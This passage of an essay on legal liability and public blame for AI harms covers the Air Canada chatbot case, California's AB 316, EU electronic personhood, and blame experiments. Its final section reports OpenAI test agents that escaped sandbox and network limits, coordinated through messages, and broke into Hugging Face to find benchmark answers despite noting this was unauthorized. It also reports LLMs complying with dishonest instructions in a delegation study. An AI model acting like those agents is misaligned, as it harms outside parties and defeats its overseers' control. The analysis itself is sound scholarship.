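The ruling is a weak basis for any general rule about AI. In a message to a legal mailing list (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Rivers also seems to use two standards. He says Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like strict liability, but the claim he was deciding requires carelessness.

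The difference didn't matter here, because the airline offered no evidence that it had taken care. But suppose it had tested the chatbot on 10,000 fare questions and corrected every wrong answer it found, and the tests had missed the one Moffatt received. Air Canada would still have to pay under strict liability, but it might not under negligence law. Moffatt would then bear the loss, even if everyone agreed that the chatbot was not a separate legal entity.

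### The autonomy defence

A defendant who claims not to be liable because the AI acted on its own is using the autonomy defence. A better version than Air Canada's would rely on the fact that courts sometimes excuse a careless person when an independent cause came between the carelessness and the harm. A shopkeeper who leaves a knife on a counter may well be liable if a small child picks it up and gets cut, but is much less likely to be liable if an adult uses it to stab someone, because the adult's free choice counts as a new cause. A defendant could argue that an AI's "decision" is also a new cause, though the obvious reply is that the AI is more like the child than the adult. The defendant's argument is close to Sparrow's argument that an autonomous weapon is the author of its own actions.

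California has barred the defence since 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law defines AI as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Claude Code and Matthias's learning lift would presumably qualify. Volkswagen's emissions software is a less clear case, since it followed rules that engineers had written.

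The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had used the defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) calls the bill "largely preemptive" and says that companies facing claims over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

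Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's analysis gives the example of XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety protocols and doesn't test the software properly on construction zones. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, and the software makes it accelerate and hit a pedestrian. XYZ can't defend itself by saying that the software decided to accelerate. It can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override and ought to bear part of the cost. The pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, which shouldn't be hard on these facts.

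TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill could create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. This was a reasonable worry about the early version, which barred the defence without listing which defences remained. The Senate then added that list, so a company that tested its software well can still defend itself by proving it did.

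But the argument that the law bars may be hard to separate from the ones it allows. Suppose XYZ had followed every protocol, and the software had accelerated for a reason that no competent engineer would have anticipated. XYZ could no longer argue that the software did this by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and the evidence for both arguments would be much the same. The California Legislature's own analysis describes the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", yet the law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will probably have to follow the text, so a careful maker of an unpredictable machine can still escape liability for negligence.

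AB 316 therefore doesn't close the gap that Matthias described, since defendants in California can still argue that they couldn't have predicted what the machine would do. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it wouldn't make anyone's case easier to prove and called it a small step. The bill is still worthwhile because it focuses the argument in court on what the company knew and did, so the court doesn't have to settle whether software can make decisions.

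The law also depends on the unstated assumption that AI systems aren't legal persons. It allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but a defendant can't easily use those words to blame an AI system while no court treats one as a person. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, a defendant might try to blame one, and a court would have to decide which half of the law prevailed.

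### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to create a special legal status "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

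The resolution's reason for this resembles Matthias's. Ordinary rules work when someone can trace the damage to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. The Parliament thought that if a robot makes its own decisions, those rules may not identify anyone who has to pay.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament takes nearly the opposite view. It says that responsibility must lie with a human for now, and that the more a robot can learn and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer should be. Sparrow, by contrast, thought that more autonomy in a machine made the people around it less responsible. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, who led the work on the proposal, said it was meant to start a discussion about liability and that electronic personality wasn't necessarily the best answer.

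*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics nonetheless wrote to the Commission calling the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought science fiction and a few sensational announcements had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. By June 2018 the letter had 257 signatories, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018).

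The signatories argued that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) summarises their argument that a human's legal personality would give a robot human rights, while a company's would wrongly imply that humans represent and direct it.

The argument about human rights is weak, because the law can give an entity some rights and duties without giving it all of them. Companies are legal persons, but they can't vote or marry. A parliament could make a robot liable for damage without giving it any of the other rights or duties that humans have. The argument about companies is better, because it raises the question of who would act for the robot and where its money would come from.

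### A debtor with nothing to pay

In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that the law could make a machine a legal person, since legal personality is a fiction that legislators use when it suits their purposes. But they argued that doing so wouldn't serve the purpose of protecting people. Humans could escape liability by assigning risky work to electronic persons, and victims who sued an electronic person might have nothing to collect.

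Their example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council had its own legal personality and borrowed money in its own name. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council couldn't repay its debts. The creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council and that no rule made its members pay them. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but rarely and unpredictably. They would have no precedents to guide them with a new kind of legal person.

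Suppose that an electronic person has €10,000 in its account and causes a loss of €1 million. What happens next depends on whether the victim also has a claim against the maker, or recourse to it:

| Arrangement | System pays | Maker pays | Insurer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse to the maker | €10,000 | €0 | €0 | €990,000 |
| Recourse to a solvent maker | €10,000 | €990,000 | €0 | €0 |
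| No recourse, but €300,000 of insurance | €10,000 | €0 | €300,000 | €690,000 |
| No recourse, but €1 million of insurance | €0 | €0 | €1 million | €0 |

Without recourse or insurance, the victim recovers only 1% of the loss, even though the system is fully liable. With recourse, the victim recovers everything, but nearly all of it comes from the maker. In that case, making the system a person achieves almost nothing, because the maker could have paid the other €10,000 as well.

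Recourse also affects how careful the maker is. Suppose the €1 million loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing €200 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from €1,000 a year to €500, so a maker who has to pay for the damage will buy it. But if the maker can lose only the €10,000 in the system's account, the safeguard would cut its expected loss from €10 a year to €5, so it has no financial reason to spend the €200.

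Companies create the same problem. Gizmodo Australia noted that a company can be sued in its own name while its owners and employees are protected, and asked whether the makers and owners of electronic persons would also escape. Limited liability is accepted for companies because it encourages people to invest, and because a company usually has a business to lose. Volkswagen, for example, could pay billions and had a car business to protect. An electronic person might have no business to lose, and once its account was empty, there would be nothing left to take. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant add that when people can't pay, courts can still use other measures, such as prison, which wouldn't work on a robot.

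### Would insurance solve the problem?

Defenders of electronic personality can reply that this argument applies only to electronic persons that can't pay damages. The law could refuse to register a system unless it had enough capital or insurance. The last row of the table shows that the victim would then be compensated. Insurance could also encourage safety if the insurer set the premium according to the risk. A premium that just covered expected claims would be €1,000 a year without the safeguard and €500 with it, so whoever paid the premium would want the safeguard. A flat premium would not provide this incentive.

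This is a good reply to the complaint that electronic persons would have no money, but it relies entirely on the insurance. Many countries require drivers to insure their cars without making the cars legal persons. The Parliament's list shows how the same could be done for robots. Someone injured by a robot would look up its number in the register, find the fund and claim from it, without having to work out whether the manufacturer, the owner or the user was at fault. Avoiding that inquiry is the main benefit for the victim, and it comes from the register and the fund.

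Giving an AI agent its own legal status might help most when the agent keeps running after its owner dies, because a fund in the agent's name would still exist. But a trustee could hold the money just as well.

Car insurers can set premiums because they have records of many similar accidents. Insurers would have much less data on a new general-purpose agent, which might cause many kinds of damage. Many losses might also occur at once. If 1,000 copies of a system had the same fault and each caused a loss of €1 million in the same week, a fund of €50 million would cover only 5% of the total. A legislature would therefore still have to decide who pays when the insurance runs out. One of the Parliament's options was to limit the liability of makers and owners who had paid into a fund. Victims would then be more certain of receiving something, but would bear any losses above the limit.

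### Duties without rights

Some proposals stop short of legal personality, or give an AI only part of it. Whether that makes sense depends on what a legal person is. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two theories. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so an AI with a single duty would already be one. The alternative, which Liebman takes from the legal theorist Visa Kurki, treats personality as a bundle of separate features, such as having fundamental rights and being open to liability. An AI could then have one or two of these features without being fully a legal person.

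Giving an AI a duty to pay compensation but no rights at all would be difficult on either theory. To pay €10,000, the system must first have €10,000, so the law has to stop other people from taking it. Someone must also be able to contest false claims on the system's behalf, or a fraudster could sue and empty the account. The system therefore needs at least some property rights and some way of defending itself in court. If it has neither, somebody else will have to hold the money and make the payment.

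Duties about how to behave don't raise this problem, because an agent can be built to obey laws without owning anything. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of academic work on governing AI agents, lists a 2025 law article by O'Keefe and colleagues, "Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws". A legislature might go further and impose certain duties on the agent itself, such as not entering a computer system without permission, and make a company pay whenever its agent broke one.

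Many criminal offences require a state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. According to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, those concepts are hard to apply to an AI, which has no state of mind that the law recognises. If an agent breaks into a computer and no human meant it to, perhaps nobody has committed the offence. A duty that referred only to the agent's behaviour could be useful here, because a court could find that the agent had broken it and then consider whether the company is responsible.

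According to the same article, an agent cannot hold a legal duty or absorb liability. That describes current law, which a legislature could change. A more serious doubt is whether a duty on the agent would add anything to a duty on the company to keep its agents out of other people's computers, since the result for the victim would be the same. The difference may mostly be in drafting, because extending existing laws on human conduct to agents might be quicker than writing a new duty of supervision for each one.

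Someone might also object that a machine can't have a duty it doesn't understand. *Formalizing rights and duties for legal personhood*, a forum post, quotes Kurki's answer to a related worry about legal transactions. He points out that sane adults are often unaware of all the legal implications of what they do. If the law required full understanding, few people could sign a lease. This is a fair point about the law, but it doesn't apply to blame.

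### Laws against AI personality

By June 2026, at least nine American states had passed or considered laws denying AI legal personality, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to legislate that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood". Liebman reports that the sponsor had warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for such things. The Regulatory Review also counts North Dakota's 2023 law as a ban, but Liebman points out that it only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes. North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to corporations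 as well, but the legislature removed the whole prohibition.

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Tennessee as still pending in June, although AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor had already signed one. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Its criminal liability provision would go further than California's AB 316, which applies only to civil claims.

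Several of these proposals respond to the fear that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant described. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Denying AI legal personality rules out the electronic person with €10,000 in its account, but not the autonomy defence, because an independent cause, such as a freak storm, needn't be a person. A company in Idaho could agree that its software is an inanimate object and still argue that the software's unexpected behaviour broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. AB 316 blocks that argument without settling whether AI is a person.

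A law denying AI legal personality doesn't determine who has to pay. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay without any such law, and a company in Utah, which has one, can still avoid paying if the plaintiff fails to prove carelessness.

Some of the bills also make claims about minds. Ohio's states that no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness or self-awareness. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare all AI systems "non-sentient" and prevent them from being anyone's spouse. These declarations are not needed to keep companies liable. The law already treats a company as a person although it isn't conscious, and a call-centre worker's consciousness doesn't relieve the employer of liability when the worker gives a customer the wrong advice.

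The Regulatory Review's article, by the head of an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects that such laws treat an open scientific question as settled. It says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years. It proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that they be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies makes a new assessment.

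The article exaggerates when it says that these laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them. They more immediately limit other branches of government. Utah's courts can't recognise an AI, an animal or a river as a legal person even if they find the arguments convincing. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

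## Experiments on blame: do people excuse humans when an AI seems to have a mind?

Many of these laws are based on the assumption that people would blame the companies behind AI systems less if they came to see those systems as persons. Johnson and Miller assumed something similar when they objected that calling computers moral agents draws attention away from their makers. These are partly predictions about psychology, and researchers have tested them by asking people whom they blame when an AI does harm. The main prediction, which we can call the shielding claim, is that the more an AI seems to have a mind, the less people blame the humans who built or used it.

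A weaker claim, that people often blame the AI as well, has much more support. For instance, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failure more than a machine-like one. But blaming an AI doesn't necessarily shield its maker, because people may still blame the maker as much as before. Similarly, a parent who learns that two children broke a window together can be as angry with each of them as if that child had done it alone.

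The way researchers measure blame can hide this difference. Suppose a woman rates a company's blame at 6 out of 7 and its AI's at 2. After reading that the AI has a personality, she raises the AI's rating to 4 but leaves the company's at 6. If the researchers had instead asked her to divide 100% of the blame between the two, and she had kept the same proportions, the company's share would have fallen from 75% to 60%, even though she blames it as much as before.

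### An algorithm that plays the guitar

In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas. They rated the AI on mental abilities such as planning and feeling emotions, and divided responsibility for what happened. On average, they gave 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

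That correlation doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the difference, so Joo ran two experiments that varied how the stories described the AI. In one, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for vaccines or one that censored important news. Some versions described the AI as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked coffee and had a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some versions called the AI Tony and said it could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. These participants divided 100% of the fault among the parties.

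| | Separate rating, plain AI | Separate rating, AI with a personality | Share, plain AI | Share, AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

When people rated each party separately, the personality increased total blame by raising it for the AI without reducing it for anyone else. The average blame ratings for the humans also rose slightly, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

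When people had to divide 100% of the blame, the company's share fell by about six points. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the AI's share rose by more than four points and the other shares had to fall by the same total. The result is also weak. Joo's one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, gave a 4.5% probability of a fall this large if the description made no difference. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 9%, which most researchers wouldn't call significant.

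The company's share fell by more than the AI's rose, while the programmer's share went up. Arithmetic doesn't explain this pattern. Perhaps an AI with a personality makes people think of the person who created it and forget the firm that paid for it. But with only 101 participants, the pattern may be noise. Joo advises caution because the result depends on how the question is asked, and the separate ratings are the better test of the shielding claim.

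### Blaming the machine and its makers together

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, with about 200 people each, that are good evidence for the weaker claim. Participants read eight short cases based on real defendants in Florida. In half of the cases an AI advised on bail or decided it, and in the other half a human judge did. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role, although they thought the human had more of a duty to get the decision right. They rated only the adviser or decision-maker, not the software's developers, so we can't tell whether blame moved away from the developers.

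The same three researchers did ask about developers in a later paper, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In one story, an AI rejects Taylor for a job. In others, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor isn't an urgent case, and in some versions Taylor then dies. Participants separately rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and its user (the employer or hospital) from 0 to 6, and explained their ratings of the AI.

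People whose explanations blamed the AI itself, with comments such as "the AI made the judgment", rated it about 1.8 points higher, other things being equal. They also rated the developer 0.3 points higher and the user about the same. People who said that nobody can blame a machine rated the developer slightly lower. The shielding claim predicts the opposite for the developer in both groups.

These results are also correlations. Lima and colleagues tried to test the effect of autonomy directly by telling some participants that the hospital's AI had learned its priorities without explicit rules. This hardly changed how autonomous the AI seemed to them, so we learn little about how people would react to an AI that did seem autonomous. One result favoured shielding. In both hospital studies, people who didn't mention the developer or user when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the AI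 more and the user slightly less.

In some versions, the AI gave Taylor's sex as the reason for its decision. This made people blame the developer and the user more but had almost no effect on how much they blamed the AI. We would think much worse of a human recruiter who admitted to rejecting someone for being a woman. So when people say an AI is to blame, they may mean something closer to "the fault was in the AI" than what they mean when they blame a person.

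*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a robot with a human and a company. Its 513 American participants read a story in which Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either a robot that can make its own decisions, a subcontracting firm, or an employee of a farming company. Jarvis knows about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Then either a dry season makes many people ill or heavy rain washes the danger away.

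Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human did, and they didn't switch to a more cautious phrase, such as "had information", when they could. Yet when people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm. They also blamed it less than they blamed the robot that got lucky with the rain, although this difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not quite when it didn't.

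Stuart and Kneer suspect that when someone gets hurt, people look harder for a responsible human. If so, an AI would do less to protect humans from blame when the harm is serious, even if people think the AI has knowledge. But the experiment didn't measure how much participants blamed the farming company that used the robot, so we don't know whether the blame that didn't go to the robot went to the company instead.

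### When nobody can blame the AI

In the last of three studies in *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that the more people blamed one agent in an interaction, the less they blamed the other. It made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. This suggests that an AI can shield someone from blame, but no better than a human colleague could. A company might therefore benefit from blaming a "rogue AI" much as it benefits from blaming a rogue employee, though it could still be liable in both cases, as Air Canada was.

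In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a loss of data and a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The jurors then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again.

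In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of that blame shifted to the victim or the user. If "the AI" had only been another name for the company behind it, all of that blame should have gone to the company.

How a juror reallocates an AI's share of the fault could cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror puts 45% of the fault on the victim, 45% on the company and 10% on the AI. If the AI's 10% goes to the company, the victim recovers $55,000. But a juror who thinks the victim and the company are equally at fault may instead raise both to 50%, and some American states award nothing to a victim who is half at fault. This could happen without anyone deciding to excuse the company, and California's ban on the autonomy defence wouldn't prevent it, because the company hasn't used that defence.

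As in Joo's last experiment, the shares had to total 100%, so we can't tell whether jurors who blamed the AI judged the company any less harshly. But in a court that apportions fault, the shares determine who pays.

### Punishing people who delegate

Most of these participants only had to say whom they blamed. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) let people reward or punish one another with real money in a laboratory experiment at a German university. Each of the 149 participants solved ten picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's earnings or take up to €4 away, depending on the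 decision-maker's choice and its outcome.

People were fairly generous even after a wrong answer:

| Available delegate | Average bonus after failing personally | Average bonus after the delegate failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 | €0.10 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €0.44 |

Only the 44-cent difference was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But that conclusion requires a test of whether 44 cents is significantly more than 10 cents, and they don't report one. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

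The effect, if real, differs from the one the shielding claim describes. The researchers deliberately gave the algorithm no name, voice or face, so it can't have protected anyone by seeming to have a mind. People punished less, and the punishment didn't move to the algorithm, which had no pay to lose. The decision-makers didn't obviously exploit this, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be due to chance.

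### Setting a goal and not asking how

A machine can also affect how people behave before anyone blames them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Ten times, participants see a die roll and report the result, earning from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6. An honest person makes about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 makes 60.

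In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some gave the machine a rule for what to report for each number. Others trained it by picking a set of example reports that was honest, somewhat dishonest or completely dishonest. The rest only set a goal, on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
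|---|---|
| Reporting them personally | About 95% |
| Giving the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Choosing examples to train it | About 50% |
| Setting only a goal | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results among those who did.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Only the most accurate position on the dial counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the dial's design can't fully explain them.

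Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. A rule such as "when the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can think of it as asking for a good result and leave the lying to the machine. They can do this without believing that the machine has a mind or deserves blame. Johnson and Verdicchio's imagined Volkswagen managers, who leave the emissions test to an AI, are in a similar position.

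The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more from machines than from humans. Human and machine delegates differed much more in whether they complied. About half of the human delegates refused to cheat fully, although complying would have earned them money. GPT-4 nearly always complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied far more than humans did. Newer models may refuse more often. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

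A manager with a vague, dishonest aim has traditionally needed employees willing to work out the details, and some employees refuse or report it. A goal-directed tool that never objects removes that check, and the manager may never have to learn what the tool did. This doesn't make the manager less blameworthy, since the people who turned the dial could see that "maximize accuracy" was at the other end.

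Observers may also partly excuse people who set only a goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro (2026) found that people gave an AI more causal responsibility for a harm when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means. But someone can see the AI as a bigger cause and still put all the blame on the person who set the goal.

### The nearest human

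In some accidents, the human closest to the machine gets more blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers.

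The usual example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel as back-up driver. According to Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), the car detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but didn't brake, and Vasquez braked too late. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

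Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, though she had the least influence over how the car worked. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor safety management and inadequate supervision of its drivers. The case supports Elish if the complaint is that Uber escaped too much of the blame. It is a weaker example of someone being blamed for what she couldn't control, because watching the road was Vasquez's job and she could have done it.

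Awad and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame in imaginary crashes where a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers and the other can override, and either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. For a machine driver, they rated either the car or its manufacturer. When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in studies of 786 and 382 people.

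Having a human back-up driver also helped the manufacturer. When the machine was the main driver and both drivers failed, its average rating was 57 with a human back-up and 68 with a second machine. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since both mistakes were the manufacturer's when both drivers were machines. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and so the carmakers. He thinks safety regulation may be needed to make up for this.

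*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blame a human more for an AI-driven car's mistakes if the car has a manual mode, even when there was no time to use it. A company could reduce the blame it receives by adding a control that is useless in an emergency. People in these experiments also preferred having a manual mode, even when it cost more and the AI drove better, so customers might pay extra for it.

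Other research may help to explain why people sometimes blame the machine and sometimes the person beside it. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) finds that people blame each party more the more they think it had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. Whether they see a mind in the AI matters only indirectly. A steering wheel makes it look as though the driver could have prevented the harm, while a company's earlier decisions about testing are easy to overlook, especially in a story that doesn't mention them.

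### Onlookers and interested parties

These experiments have limits that could hide a real shielding effect. Most participants read a few paragraphs about strangers, and reading that an algorithm likes the guitar is very different from working with a conversational AI assistant every day. Joo's data come from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The sums at stake were small, from a few cents in the die-roll task to a few euros in the German laboratory. Many samples consisted of American volunteers on survey websites, who may be more comfortable with technology than most jurors.

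Participants also had no reason to protect anyone, unlike an executive whose product has hurt someone. Joo notes that earlier work by Dong and Bocian found that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. If so, asking onlookers whom they blame will miss some of the shielding, because the people most inclined to blame the AI are the ones who stand to benefit. However, the evidence that others believe them is weak.

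Public opinion is also a poor guide to who deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer reply that blame is a social practice, and that blaming machines will eventually have moral and legal significance if enough people do it. Public opinion does matter in practice, because jurors are members of the public and companies worry about their reputations. But a common practice can still be unfair. A driver who has no time to use a car's manual mode has no more control over the crash than a driver whose car doesn't have one. By the control condition, the manual mode therefore can't make the driver more to blame, however many people think it does.

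## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026: who answers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. After the Uber crash, people could divide the blame among a back-up driver, a car and a company. There were fewer candidates in this case because OpenAI had built the models, chosen the task and run the test, which made it developer, deployer and user at once.

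### A test the agents wouldn't abandon

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and an agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, left messages for one another and looked for answers elsewhere. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in those messages.

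The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figures come from METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents also copied four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs*. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

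The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer from an earlier shortcut. Some kept going because they had read that the test also checks how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a failure related to OpenAI's, in which Claude models reached the internet from third-party test set-ups and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Responsibility is harder to divide in Anthropic's case because one company built the model and another supplied the set-up, whereas OpenAI had no such partner.

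### The agents that stopped

The agents were pursuing goals, since they kept trying new methods for days. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the others, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". They were also the source of the harm in the minimal sense that their own behaviour produced the break-in. It is hard to say whether to count 700 sources or one, because most of the attack came from copies of a single model that were dividing up the work.

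It is harder to decide whether OpenAI's agents deserve blame than it was for Replit's agent, which named the reason against its action only after Lemkin asked. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote down the reason beforehand. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Others read the messages and withdrew, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, this looks like a process that can recognise a moral reason and sometimes act on it.

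But OpenAI chose these examples, and it doesn't say how many agents refused. METR's figures imply that about 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but some of them may have had nothing to contribute. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

The agents' conduct also depended heavily on their set-up. OpenAI later found that giving agents ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during this test. People also behave worse in bad surroundings, but we expect a responsible adult to know not to burgle a stranger without being reminded. On this evidence, the agents' apparent grasp of right and wrong seems too dependent on their set-up to support blame, and we still don't know whether they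 felt anything or had ends of their own. If they did deserve some blame, OpenAI wouldn't automatically deserve less, just as Steven Green's guilt didn't excuse the officers who kept him on duty.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks:
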